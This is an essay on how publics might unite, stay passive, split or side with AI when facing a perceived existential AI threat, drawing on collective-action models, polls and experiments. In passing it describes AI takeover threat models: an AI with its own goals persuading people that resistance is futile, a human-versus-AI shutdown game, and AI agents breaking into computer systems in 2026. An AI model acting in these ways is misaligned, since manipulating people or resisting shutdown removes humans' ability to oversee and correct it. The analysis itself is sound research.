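# How Publics Would Respond to a Perceived Existential Threat from AI

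## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

A perceived existential threat is a danger that people believe, rightly or wrongly, could kill all humans or permanently end human control of the future. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 per cent of respondents were concerned that artificial intelligence (AI) could threaten human survival. No one yet knows what they would do if they came to believe AI was such a threat, because no public has faced a danger of this kind before.

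People who discuss AI risk disagree fundamentally about how publics would respond. The hopeful view starts from the fact that extinction would be bad for almost everyone. In civil wars and revolutions, people with many competing interests still start fighting quite quickly once they see a chance to coordinate and win. If an AI were trying to take over, nearly everyone would share an interest in stopping it, apart from a small fringe that welcomes the end of the world. So coordination ought to be easier than in those conflicts, provided that people see the danger coming.

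*Humanity's Lack of Unity Will Lead to AGI Catastrophe*, an entry in an essay contest on AI risk, takes the opposite view. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across most intellectual work.) The essay says humanity could unite but predicts that it will not, because of corporate agendas, bias, propaganda and infighting, including among AI safety researchers. It does not really try to show that these causes would outweigh the fear of death. The poor record of states on global problems such as climate change is better evidence for pessimism, because many states hold back even though all of them stand to lose.

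### Why a shared interest may not be enough

Both views could be right about people's interests. A shared interest in an outcome does not by itself give each person a reason to help bring it about. In a collective action problem, everyone gains if enough people contribute, but each person is tempted to leave the work to others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* gives an example from David Hume. Two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, since each knows that the project fails if he drops out. But a thousand neighbours cannot, because each looks for an excuse to leave the work to the rest. In a pure coordination problem, by contrast, people lack only information, as when two friends agree to meet at the cathedral and go to different churches. The hopeful view is that resistance to AI is mostly a coordination problem, in which people act once they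 have the information.

People can be tempted to leave the work of preventing extinction to others, even though they would die too if it happened. Suppose, for illustration, that one person's month of campaigning lowers the chance of extinction by one in a billion, and that she values her own life at 10 million dollars. If she considers only her own life, the month is worth one cent to her. If she values the lives of the other eight billion people as much as her own, it is worth about 80 million dollars. People's willingness to campaign may therefore depend heavily on how much they care about others.

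A common human identity might extend it. This is the sense of belonging to humanity as a group that outranks nation, party or religion. Jackson, Castelo and Gray (2020), in *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?*, call it panhumanism. They cite research on roommates from different ethnic groups, in which those who defined themselves by their common humanity were more likely to become friends than those who defined themselves by ethnicity. They suggest that robots that take human jobs might have a similar effect, because the differences between people look small next to a machine. In a newspaper article, *Why having robot co-workers might make you less prejudiced*, Jackson, Gray and Castelo (2020) compared this with the film *Independence Day*, in which the people of Earth drop their quarrels to fight off an alien attack. Realistic group conflict theory, which traces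 prejudice to competition for scarce resources, implies instead that people who fear for their jobs will turn on immigrants and anyone else who competes for the jobs that remain.

An older solution is force. Thomas Hobbes argued that a sovereign with the power to punish makes cooperation sensible even for selfish people. A public that wants to stop AI therefore needs enough pressure to move a government, which can then compel citizens who weren't persuaded to contribute. But no sovereign rules over governments, and each of them may be tempted to leave restraint to the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes climate change as this kind of problem between nations.

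### Four responses

People who perceived an existential threat from AI could unite against it, which means setting aside other quarrels and making real sacrifices for a common effort. They could stay passive because they think the cause is hopeless, expect someone else to deal with the threat, or have more pressing worries. They could clash over what to do. Even people who agree about the danger may form factions (groups that act together on the issue against others) over who should pay and whom to trust with enforcement. Some people could also side with AI.

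People can have ordinary motives for siding with AI. Some expect to profit. Others feel attached to an AI companion, a chatbot they use for friendship, romance or emotional support. Successionists think it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the reasoning behind different opinions on AI risk, also records speakers who expect superintelligent AI to protect humanity from nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and climate change. Someone who believes that will oppose a ban on AI out of concern for human survival. This person and supporters of the ban may see each other as traitors.

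Mathematicians, whose work AI has begun to take over, already show much of this range. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) sorts their reactions into groups whose names come mostly from a trilogy by the novelist Liu Cixin. In the novels, humanity learns that an alien fleet will arrive in roughly four centuries and splits into factions that agree on the facts but disagree about what follows from them. Adventist mathematicians think AI has made human mathematics a waste of time, and Redemptionists want to work on improving AI. Triumphalists are waiting for AI to reach its limits. Capitulationists see no future for themselves and embrace AI to make a living. Wallfacers hide their ideas to keep rivals and machines from taking them.

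None of Liu's eight groups is a united front, although Liu mentions an Association for Human Mathematics, which dates from September 2026 and aims to protect mathematics as a human endeavour. The threat here is to careers, and Liu calls the labels caricatures and doesn't say how many people fit each one. Still, if one profession with a common training divides this finely, a whole society probably will too. All four responses are likely to occur at once, so the important questions are how common each one is and who gives it. For example, a few people who side with AI matter more if they run the data centres.

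### Many publics, and three steps from perception to action

A single public contains groups that see AI differently. *UK Compass*, a December 2025 survey of British adults, sorted its respondents into six groups by how they think and feel about AI. Two of these groups are deeply worried about AI but have little else in common. Pragmatic Sceptics are highly educated, use AI heavily and lean towards the Green Party. Alarmed Populists are older, use AI less, almost never trust the government to control it, and vote for the Greens or for Reform UK, a right-wing populist party. A British government that wanted to unite the country against AI would have to win over both groups.

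In the United States, worry about AI ending humanity increasingly divides along ideological lines. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61 per cent of liberals are concerned, up from 42 per cent in 2023, while the figure for conservatives is almost unchanged at 44 per cent. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) warned of a similar risk in the dispute between researchers who stress AI's present harms and those who stress future ones. It cautioned that if people saw only two camps, partisan politics could take over the debate and leave regulation deadlocked.

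People in any of these publics can fail to respond at three points. First, they have to perceive the threat. Second, they have to give it issue priority, which means ranking it high among the problems that decide their vote or effort. Third, they have to act, whether by voting on the issue, giving money, joining a campaign or accepting limits on a tool they like. Issue priority is different from stated worry. In *UK Compass*, 69 per cent of respondents were concerned about the future of AI, but only a low single-digit share named it when asked which issues mattered most.

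Action looks even rarer. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, observe that three years of prominent warnings about extinction produced no mass mobilisation, and that very few people searched the web for "AI extinction". They write as advocates who want to mobilise the public by other means, and web searches are a crude measure of political action, but their distinction between concern and mobilisation still holds.

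The steps need not come in this order. *UK Compass* argues that people encounter AI through problems they already rank high, such as the cost of living and jobs, so a low ranking for "AI" understates its political weight. A worker who loses a job may campaign against AI without thinking about extinction, and the resulting restrictions could still slow AI. This makes it hard to infer people's motives from their behaviour. An observer who sees a crowd outside a data centre cannot tell from that alone whether the people there fear for humanity or for their wages.

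### How AI differs from an asteroid or an invader

Unlike an asteroid, AI is useful to the people it may threaten. In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll of October 2026, reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 57 per cent of Americans called AI bad for society, yet 50 per cent called it good for them personally. People who benefit from AI would lose something every day by giving it up, in return for protection from a danger they may never see.

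An article in The Conversation objects to talking about AI as if it had come from outer space, because humans write its code, fund its development and control its regulation. This ought to make AI easier to stop than an asteroid, since governments know who the makers are and can give them orders. But the makers have money, influence and a great deal to lose. In *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, Park and Tegmark (2023) accuse powerful people with a stake in AI of playing down its future dangers and presenting its spread as inevitable. By 2026 that description fitted only part of the industry, because some technology leaders had issued warnings and called for a slower pace.

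Experts also dispute the danger. Astronomers may disagree for a while about an asteroid's path, but further observations settle the matter. In the dispute over AI, by contrast, some people think the warning itself does harm. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) calls this the distraction argument, which holds that talk of a future catastrophe draws attention and resources away from the damage AI systems already do. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru, whom the paper cites, regards such talk as a diversion by the same people who invest heavily in AI companies. A citizen who hears well-qualified people on both sides has a sensible reason to wait.

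AI systems produce language, so they can take part in the argument about themselves. *Humanity’s Lack of Unity Will Lead to AGI Catastrophe* contains a small, harmless example, a poem by ChatGPT in which machines come to rule because humans "fell to bickering". Invading armies also use propaganda, but few people would ask them for advice about work or marriage, as people do with AI systems. A company could use its AI system to persuade people that resistance is futile or wrong, and an AI system with its own goals could do the same.

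### Slow and sudden threats

How the threat arrives probably matters as much as its size. A slow, disputed threat grows in steps small enough to explain away, as some jobs disappear, people hand more decisions to software, and experts argue about where this is leading. A sudden, visible threat starts at a clear time and gives people something to blame. If an AI system openly attacked a country's power grid, the government might well benefit from a rally effect, a short-lived rise in support for leaders and in national unity. A slow threat has no single event to trigger this effect.

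Digital artists faced a slow-moving threat in 2022. Image generators were promising but flawed, and while some artists raised the alarm, others thought the danger was hype. According to Park and Tegmark, the generators improved so much within a year that many artists lost their income.

Research on automation suggests that whom people blame for job losses depends on how visible the cause is. The Institute for the Future of Work's *Could a rising robot workforce make humans less prejudiced?* summarises Jackson and colleagues' explanation for two conflicting patterns. When firms shed jobs gradually by not replacing people who leave, the cause is hard to see and prejudice against other groups rises. A robot that visibly takes a human's place gives the people affected something in common.

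The hopeful view depends on the threat appearing suddenly and early enough to leave time for a response. If the first unmistakable sign is the takeover itself, unity will not help much. Some advocates of a ban on advanced AI therefore look to warning shots, which are accidents that frighten people without destroying them, while others expect more from anger over lost jobs. The question became practical in 2026, when AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into real computer systems. Technology leaders called for a slowdown, and The Pulse of NH reports that President Trump called the warnings a "hoax".

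### The kinds of evidence

Nobody can run the experiment that would answer the question, so the evidence is indirect. One source is formal models, which researchers use to derive consequences from assumptions about people's incentives. Park and Tegmark, for instance, model two movements that fight a series of battles. They assume that members maximise their expected payoff and that a larger coalition forms only if every member agrees. Such a model can show when members would benefit from uniting, but not that real people would then unite.

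In laboratory experiments, researchers observe real people and can use random assignment to draw conclusions about causes, but the stakes are tiny. In one experiment by Jackson and colleagues, online participants read a short article that presented robot workers either as here to stay or as a fad. The two groups then differed in prejudice by about a fifth of a standard deviation, which is a small effect and very different from a response to feared extinction.

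Opinion polls cover whole countries and are good at showing who worries. But respondents can say they are "concerned" without giving anything up, so their answers are weak evidence of what they would sacrifice. Research on risk perception and persuasion helps explain why concern doesn't lead to action, but much of it is about other dangers. Trippenbach and colleagues, for example, rely on studies of how people avoid reminders of their own death.

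Statements by people who favour AI show that such views exist, but not how common they are. In *Why They Disagree*, only five speakers argue that AI will rescue humanity from other threats. People facing past threats felt real fear and made real sacrifices, but each threat differed from AI in several ways at once, and historians cannot test which difference mattered. The reaction to the incidents of 2026 is the closest thing to direct evidence, but it spans only a few months so far, and people who are angry or frightened about computer break-ins do not necessarily believe that humanity may die out.

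## Mathematical models of uniting against a shared threat

In 1965 the economist Mancur Olson argued that free riding, or leaving shared work to others, gets worse as a group grows. He concluded that large groups supply too little of the goods their members share, even when every member wants them, and that small groups with a lot at stake tend to beat large groups whose members each have a little at stake. By this argument, a handful of AI companies should find it easier to organise than the public does.

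Olson's remedy was selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person contributes. For example, a trade union can reserve legal help for its members. A campaign to prevent extinction has less to offer only to its supporters, because its success would also protect everyone else. Collective action can also succeed in what economists call a privileged group, where one member gains so much from the shared good that it is worth providing alone. A great power that feared for its whole population might bear most of the cost of a global effort for this reason, but it would still have to get other countries to stop building AI.

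*Societal and technological progress* (2025) warns that free riding could undermine a joint effort against existential risk from AI even after people have started it. They may not start it at all, because they first have to agree on which near-term sacrifices are acceptable and whose vision of a good future to follow.

### Thresholds and trust

Free riding is less tempting when a shared effort fails outright unless enough people join. Researchers call this the collective-risk dilemma. *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (2026) models it as a game and lists the spread of AI among its examples. Every player starts with some money and decides whether to give up part of it. If enough players give, everyone keeps what they have left. If too few give, everyone loses what they have left with some probability, called the risk.

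Suppose six players have 10 dollars each, a contribution costs 3 dollars, and the group needs three contributors. A player who expects fewer than two others to contribute should keep her money, because the group would fall short even with her contribution. If she expects three or more, she should also keep it, because the group is safe without her. But if she expects exactly two, her choice decides whether the group has enough contributors. Contributing leaves her with 7 dollars for certain, while holding back leaves her with either 10 dollars or nothing. If she cares only about her average payoff, she should contribute whenever the chance of ending up with nothing is above 30 per cent.

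Below that level of risk, nobody contributes. Above it, there are two stable outcomes, one in which nobody contributes and one in which exactly three players do. Which one occurs depends on what the players expect of each other. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) summarizes earlier research as showing that the risk of collective failure can turn a trap into a coordination problem. Laboratory experiments have tested this with real money.

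Group size still matters a great deal. Suppose players lose everything if their group fails, and one player thinks each of the others has a 50 per cent chance of contributing. In the group of six, she ends up with an average of 5.69 dollars if she contributes and 5.00 if she doesn't. In a group of 1,000 that needs 500 contributors, the same beliefs give her an average of 3.68 dollars if she contributes and still 5.00 if she doesn't, because her chance of making the decisive contribution has dropped from 31 per cent to under 3 per cent. So a threshold alone doesn't solve Olson's problem for a whole public. It probably helps more when a few organisations or governments have to act and each knows that the effort will fail without its contribution.

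Cooperation is harder because nobody knows how many people it would take to stop a dangerous AI project. *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* points out that players need a known threshold to coordinate around. In its model, players can pay to learn the threshold, which sometimes helps the group and sometimes hurts it. A person who learns that the threshold is out of reach, or already met, has a good reason to keep her money. Sharing the information within groups allows cooperation to start at lower levels of risk. False information does harm, especially when it starts with well-connected people.

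People also need to know what others know. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) models a revolt that succeeds only if enough people join, so each person joins when she thinks success is likely enough to justify the burden of joining. A clear public signal helps people act together because everyone knows that everyone else has seen it. Personalised news feeds weaken this shared knowledge because people cannot tell what others are being shown. The model assumes this effect rather than measuring it, but it suggests that showing an AI disaster on every television channel would help people coordinate more than warning the same number of people individually.

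A conditional pledge is a practical way to create trust. On *March to Stop Superintelligence*, a web page for the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, people can pledge to march in Washington for a treaty banning superintelligence (AI much smarter than any human). The pledge takes effect only if 100,000 people make it, because a small march can send the wrong message. In *Conditional Kickstarter for the "Don't Build It" March*, the page's designer hoped to pass 1,000 pledges, the minimum at which he expected people to think the march might happen. Some commenters preferred to start with a march of 10,000. One recalled that the 2011 Moscow rallies grew after people saw that attending was safe.

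The page's counter has shown 1,056 pledges, about 1 per cent of the target. Signing takes about 30 seconds and carries no risk of marching in a tiny crowd, so lack of trust in others can't fully explain the low number. The organisers had not promoted the march heavily, and most people who might sign have presumably never heard of it.

People who pledge to take part also don't always show up. *Safe Collective Expression with Social Assurance Contracts* (2026) models people who fear what will happen to them if they speak out and too few others do. In the model, some people who decide to act may not follow through, and a person answers the call only if she can tolerate the risk of ending up exposed without protection. This would matter for AI company employees who fear for their jobs.

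### A war fought in battles

Threshold games count contributors but include little detail about how a movement is organised. Park and Tegmark address this by modelling two movements in conflict. One wants to restrict AI to uses that assist people, and the other wants AI to replace people without such limits. The first movement consists of *m* equal groups and the second of *n* equal groups. The second has *s* times the total strength of the first, where strength includes money, people, public support and morale.

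In each battle, one group from each side meets, and the odds depend on the relative strength of the two groups. The restricting movement wins a battle with probability 1/(1 + *sm*/*n*). It wins the war when it is *n* battles ahead and loses when it is *m* battles behind. Mathematicians know this as the gambler's ruin problem, in which two players bet until one has no money left. The restricting movement's chance of winning the war is

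q = (1 − (sm/n)^m) / (1 − (sm/n)^(m+n))

unless *sm* equals *n*, in which case it is *m*/(*m* + *n*). The formula gives the following chances against an opponent made up of ten groups.

| Groups in the restricting movement | Equal strength (s = 1) | Opponent twice as strong (s = 2) | Opponent four times as strong (s = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.08 |
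| 4 | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.01 |

Unity is best only against a strong opponent. A united movement has better odds in each battle but loses the war if it loses the first one, while a movement split in two can survive a defeat. Suppose ten equal groups face an opponent twice as strong as any one of them. Splitting into two blocs lowers their chance of winning a battle from 0.83 to 0.71, but the ability to survive a defeat slightly outweighs that loss. If the opponent is four times as strong, splitting lowers the chance from 0.71 to 0.56, and the ability to survive a defeat no longer makes up for it. Unity becomes the better choice at a strength of about 2.5. Park and Tegmark prove that against any sufficiently strong opponent, complete unity is best and every further split makes things worse. The proof also covers versions with more luck in battle or an advantage for the defender.

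A movement that underestimates its opponent can therefore split into too many groups. If the two sides were equally strong, the movement would do best to form four groups. But if the opponent were four times as strong, those four groups would have less than a 1 per cent chance of winning, compared with 60 per cent for a united movement.

The benefit of a second life comes partly from how the model is built. A real coalition usually survives losing a vote in parliament, so the model probably makes unity look riskier than it is.

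### Five reasons to hold out

Park and Tegmark then ask whether members would agree to unite. Each pays a one-off cost *c* for greater unity. If the movement wins, each receives a benefit *b* in every later period, which counts for less the further away it is. The rate *r* measures how steeply members discount the future. A member holds out when

(1/(e^r − 1)) × (b/c) × (gain in q) < 1

where the gain is the increase in the movement's chance of winning. Take a movement of two groups that could merge into one against ten opposing groups with four times its strength. The gain is 0.21. Suppose a period is a year, and a patient member discounts at 0.05 and expects a yearly benefit equal to the cost. The left-hand side is then 4.2, so she joins. Changing one of her values or beliefs at a time gives the other rows below.

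| Member | What differs | Left-hand side | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient and well informed | nothing | 4.2 | joins |
| Myopic | r = 0.5 | 0.33 | holds out |
| Naive | believes b/c = 0.2 | 0.83 | holds out |
| Collaborationist | believes b/c = −1 | −4.2 | holds out |
| Defeatist | believes s = 15 | 0.11 | holds out |
| Complacent | believes s = 0.5 | −0.78 | holds out |

Myopic members care too little about later years to accept a loss now. With these numbers, members switch to holding out when the discount rate *r* rises above about 0.19. One sentence in the paper mistakenly says they hold out when *r* is low, but the inequality and the rest of the argument show that they do so when *r* is high.

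Naive members underestimate how much the other side's victory would hurt them. Collaborationists believe they will gain from it, so they would refuse to unite even if it required no sacrifice. Defeatists think a united movement would have about a 0.6 per cent chance of winning, which hardly justifies the sacrifice. Complacent members think victory is almost certain without uniting. In this example, they even believe that uniting would lower the chance of winning from 99 to 95 per cent, because they see no need to risk everything on one group.

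The paper is mainly about lost livelihoods. If the danger is extinction, the benefit of winning is far larger, and the five reasons for refusing to join are no longer equally important. Suppose the benefit *b* is 100 times the cost *c*. A myopic member then refuses only if she gives next year less than a twentieth of the weight she gives this year, which would be extreme. The defeatist in the table joins too, because even a small chance of survival is worth the cost. She would refuse only if she thought the situation was close to hopeless. Naivety hardly applies to people who already perceive an existential threat. Collaborationists and complacent members still refuse, because higher stakes strengthen their reasons. The model therefore suggests that, among people who perceive the threat, those who refuse would be the ones who welcome the outcome, have lost all hope or expect an easy victory.

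### How far the model can be trusted

The model's least realistic assumption for a whole public is that any member can veto unity. This removes free riding, because nobody can refuse to join and still benefit from the unity of the others. Even in a movement of millions, each member is in the position of one of Hume's two neighbours. If the movement could instead unite without the patient member in the table, and she contributed a millionth of the gain, she would join only if *b* were about 240,000 times *c*.

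Giving every member a veto also overstates the power of holdouts. If each of 10,000 members agreed with a probability of 99.9 per cent, the chance that all of them agreed would be about 1 in 22,000. Real movements go ahead without the people who refuse. The veto assumption is more realistic for governments and companies. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that stopping the race would require all the relevant governments and companies to coordinate.

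The opponent in the model is a human movement that promotes AI, not an AI with its own goals. A single AI system, or many copies with the same goal, would be better modeled as one group than as ten. Against a single group four times as strong, a united movement's chance of winning is 0.20 instead of 0.60. Uniting is still better than splitting into two groups, which would lower the chance to 0.12.

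Park and Tegmark openly take a side. They call one movement pro-human, label the other anti-human in some figures, and suggest how the first could use their results. The names of the five reasons reflect the same judgement, as few people would call themselves naive or complacent. The mathematics doesn't require this judgement, because a person who correctly expects to benefit from AI also has a negative *b* and would be right to stay out.

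Park and Tegmark illustrate their theory with historical examples, which they call preliminary support. In 1796–97 Napoleon's 38,000 troops beat 52,000 Piedmontese and Austrians by fighting the two armies separately. In the Second World War 36,000 British troops routed 150,000 Italians whose positions were too far apart to support one another. Park and Tegmark also cite corporate campaigns that split environmentalists. All of these cases fit the theory, and they don't count the cases in which a divided side won or a united one lost. Soldiers also follow orders, so battles can show that division is dangerous but not why volunteers would choose division.

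### Bystanders who may not be next

People can fail to unite against a shared threat even when none of them is mistaken. *First They Came for the Others* (Che, Huang and Lim, 2026) models an attacker who strikes one victim while a second potential victim watches. The second stays out of the defence because the attack may have nothing to do with her. She would join if she knew she was next, so free riding and lack of trust don't explain her absence.

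A potential victim joins the fight against the attacker only if the probability that she will be attacked next is above (p₂ℓ + d)/ℓ, where ℓ is what she loses if the attacker conquers her, d is her loss from the fighting itself, and p₂ is the attacker's chance of winning against both victims together. If ℓ is 10, d is 2 and p₂ is 0.3, the threshold is 0.5.

A higher cost of attacking can make it easier to divide the victims. In the simplest version of the model, the probability that the bystander is next is (1 − c)/(1 + c), where *c* is now the cost of an attack as a share of the largest possible gain. At a cost of 0.2, the probability is 0.67 and she joins. At 0.6, it is 0.25 and she can reasonably stay out, because an attacker who accepts such a high cost seems to have an exceptional reason for choosing this victim.

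Che and colleagues do not discuss AI, but their idea also applies to a slow threat. When illustrators lose their work, accountants have to judge whether illustration was a special case. A shocking AI accident might also look like a freak event because it broke every norm. If the model is right, early victims can win support by showing that the harm is part of a wider pattern, while those responsible will want to present it as a one-off. Extinction is different because it would harm everyone. People who recognise that danger can't assume that only others will be harmed, though they may still have some of the other reasons for staying out.

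### Later models of AI conflict

Most later formal work on AI catastrophe models firms or states and leaves out the public. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms race to build more capable AI, and a disaster would end both firms' profits. The trailing firm always races, while the leader moves a certain distance beyond what safety research can handle and then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up.

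*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states and finds that both will pause out of self-interest if they think a catastrophe would be harmful enough, but both will race if each fears being overtaken more than it fears catastrophe. A frightened public might push governments towards pausing by making a disaster more politically damaging for them, but the model does not include public pressure.

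Protesters have tried to apply such pressure to companies. *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (Sloan, 2026) describes marchers demanding that the head of each major AI laboratory publicly commit to a pause if every other major laboratory credibly does the same. This is a conditional pledge of the kind used for the Washington march. No company would have to stop alone, but any laboratory could block the pause by refusing to commit. Sloan joined because of this demand and would have stayed away from a general protest against AI, which suggests that a precise condition can attract some people as well as reassure them.

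*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models a game between humans and an AI. The AI can cooperate with humans or turn on them, and humans can trust it or shut it down first. If humans suspect that the AI will turn hostile, their best choice is to shut it down. But the model treats humans as a single decision-maker, so it can't be used to predict whether a divided public would allow the shutdown.

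Leaders may also divide the public on purpose. *Polarization by Design* (2025) models elites who need majority approval and can pay to change public opinion. Because they don't know what they will want approved later, they often gain from keeping the public split. AI makes persuasion cheaper, so they move towards a split faster. Competition between elites can have the opposite effect, because a group in power may prefer a united public that rivals would find hard to win over. In Park and Tegmark's model, an opponent who was four times as strong and could split a united movement into three would cut the movement's chance of winning from 0.60 to 0.08.

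A movement that unites may prompt its opponents to unite too. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises accounts of gradual AI catastrophe for leaving out conflict, including the countermobilisation a movement provokes. Park and Tegmark's model also leaves out countermobilisation, since the other side stays in ten groups whatever the restricting movement does. If a merger of two groups led the ten to merge too, the restricting movement's chance of winning would fall from 0.39 to 0.20, and it would have done better to stay divided.

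## Laboratory experiments on cooperation and common identity

In theory, a group can save itself from a shared disaster if its members know how much effort is needed and trust one another to contribute. Since 2008, experimenters have tested this by giving small groups real money and threatening to take it away.

### Paying to avoid a shared disaster

Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008), in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, ran the original collective-risk game with groups of six. Each player started with €40 and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If a group missed the €120 target, its players had a 90, 50 or 10 per cent chance of losing whatever money they had left, depending on the version of the game. Five of ten groups reached the target when the risk was 90 per cent, one of ten did at 50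 per cent, and none did at 10 per cent.

Some of those failures made financial sense. A player who contributed her fair share of €20 was certain to keep the other €20 if the group succeeded. If nobody contributed, she would keep an average of €36 at 10 per cent risk and €20 at 50 per cent, so she gained nothing from success. At 90 per cent she would keep an average of only €4, which gave every group a strong reason to succeed. Half of those groups still failed, mostly by a narrow margin, and their members usually lost what money they had left after contributing much of it.

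The result at low risk is hard to apply to extinction. Most people would pay a great deal to avoid a 10 per cent chance of dying, even though few would pay €20 to avoid a 10 per cent chance of losing €40. The failures at 90 per cent risk are more worrying, because those players agreed on the danger and knew exactly how much money would prevent it.

The players had a second reason to give, since a successful group's money paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change, according to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*. That study repeated the 90 per cent version and compared it with games in which players started with anything from €20 to €60. The poorer players bore more than their fair share of the effort. A public asked to give up the benefits of AI would start from much greater inequality, and people could quarrel over that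 even if they agreed on the danger.

Milinski's players could see what others gave but couldn't discuss it. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, players who could share their mood and expectations did better, even in culturally mixed groups. Communication helped cooperative players keep contributing after the group had fallen behind, but it had no effect on committed free riders. The study concludes that climate negotiators may gain more from drawing on existing goodwill than from trying to convert sceptics, and the same may be true of people who campaign about AI.

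### When nobody knows where the threshold lies

Players in these games know how much they have to raise. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) did not give some of their 400 students this information. The students played in groups of ten, and each had €11 to spend on poker chips for the group. The first ten chips cost 10 cents each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip paid 5 cents to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged a number of chips, but neither was binding.

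In one version of the game, the students knew both the threshold and the loss. In another, they knew the threshold but only that the loss would be between €10 and €20. In a third, they knew the loss but only that the threshold would be between 100 and 200 chips. In a fourth, they knew only the ranges for both. A spinning wheel determined the unknown values after everyone had bought their chips.

Uncertainty about the size of the loss did no harm. Eight of ten groups avoided the disaster when they knew everything, and all ten did when they didn't know how much they stood to lose. But none of the 20 groups that were uncertain about the threshold avoided it. Sixteen bought too few chips to have any chance of escape, and the other four still faced at least an 80 per cent chance of disaster.

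The students who didn't know the threshold proposed buying more chips than the other groups (about 167 on average, compared with about 150) but bought fewer (under 80). Around four in five of them bought fewer than they had pledged. When the threshold was known, 98 per cent kept their pledges, and only two groups missed the threshold, each because one member fell far short.

The reason is that uncertainty about the threshold weakens each player's incentive to buy chips. If the threshold is known to be 150 and a player expects the others to buy 135 chips, she can avoid losing €15 by buying the last 15. If the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, each extra chip within that range lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That is worth 15 cents to her on average, and every chip also pays her 5 cents, but the chip costs her €1. The chip is worth €2 to the ten members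 together, so the group would do best to buy all 200, even though each member would do best to let the others buy them.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, looked for the point at which cooperation breaks down. Their model predicted that it would fail once the range of possible thresholds exceeded about 16 chips.

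| Threshold | Groups certain to avoid disaster | Players who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

When the threshold was between 145 and 155, the six groups that were not certain to avoid disaster still had at least a 30 per cent chance of avoiding it. When the threshold was between 140 and 160, every group met disaster. The figures in the first and last rows match those of the 2012 paper, so they probably come from the same sessions and shouldn't count as a replication.

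This matters for AI because researchers don't know its tipping point, which is how capable a system must become before humans lose control of it. They also don't know how much restraint would prevent that. A company considering whether to cancel its next model is like a student deciding whether to contribute an expensive chip. Cancelling would cost the company a lot and lower the danger slightly, and most of that benefit would go to other people. The company can also tell itself that the model will probably be safe. If the experiments are a guide, leaders will announce ambitious goals, promise less than the goals require and then do less than they promised.

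The experiments also suggest that people can cooperate without agreeing on how bad the disaster would be. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone and someone who expects it to end human control could still work together. But every student knew that the loss would be at least €10. Many people doubt that AI poses any such danger, and no version of the game included players who believed there was no threshold.

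The stakes were also very low. In Barrett and Dannenberg's model, full cooperation can last if the loss is at least 95 cents for every chip in the range of possible thresholds. For a range of 100 chips, that means €95, more than three times what each student received. Extinction would be a far greater loss relative to the cost of preventing it. A government that could noticeably lower the risk might therefore have good reason to hold back even without knowing the threshold, as long as it trusted other governments to do the same. Higher stakes do less to motivate an ordinary citizen, because her own effort barely changes the outcome.

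Better warnings might help by narrowing the range of possible thresholds. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports that early experiments are encouraging. But a warning that narrowed the range from 100 chips to 20 would still have left it too wide for Barrett and Dannenberg's students to cooperate successfully, and a real warning may come too late to act on. For AI, people may not even agree on the odds. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* reviews studies with conflicting results on whether groups do even worse when they don't know how likely each possible threshold is.

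Barrett and Dannenberg recommend enforcement instead. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it. Once enough countries had joined, the others had more to lose from the restrictions than they could gain from free riding. Enforcement of this kind works without a known tipping point, but somebody first has to persuade enough governments to join.

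### Summer camps and common identity

Researchers who use money games treat players as separate individuals. Other psychologists have asked whether a shared problem can change whom people see as part of their own group. The most famous study took place in 1954, when Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues brought 22 boys aged about eleven to a summer camp at Robbers Cave State Park in Oklahoma. They divided the boys into two groups, kept them apart for about a week and then set them against each other in a tournament with prizes. The groups traded insults, burned each other's flags and raided each other's cabins.

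Bringing the groups together for meals and entertainment didn't help. Hostility fell after the staff arranged problems that neither group could easily solve alone, such as a blocked water supply and a truck that wouldn't start. Sherif called these shared aims superordinate goals. At a camp in 1949 he had tried giving the boys a common opponent from outside, but he came to prefer shared goals because a common enemy can move the hostility to a larger scale.

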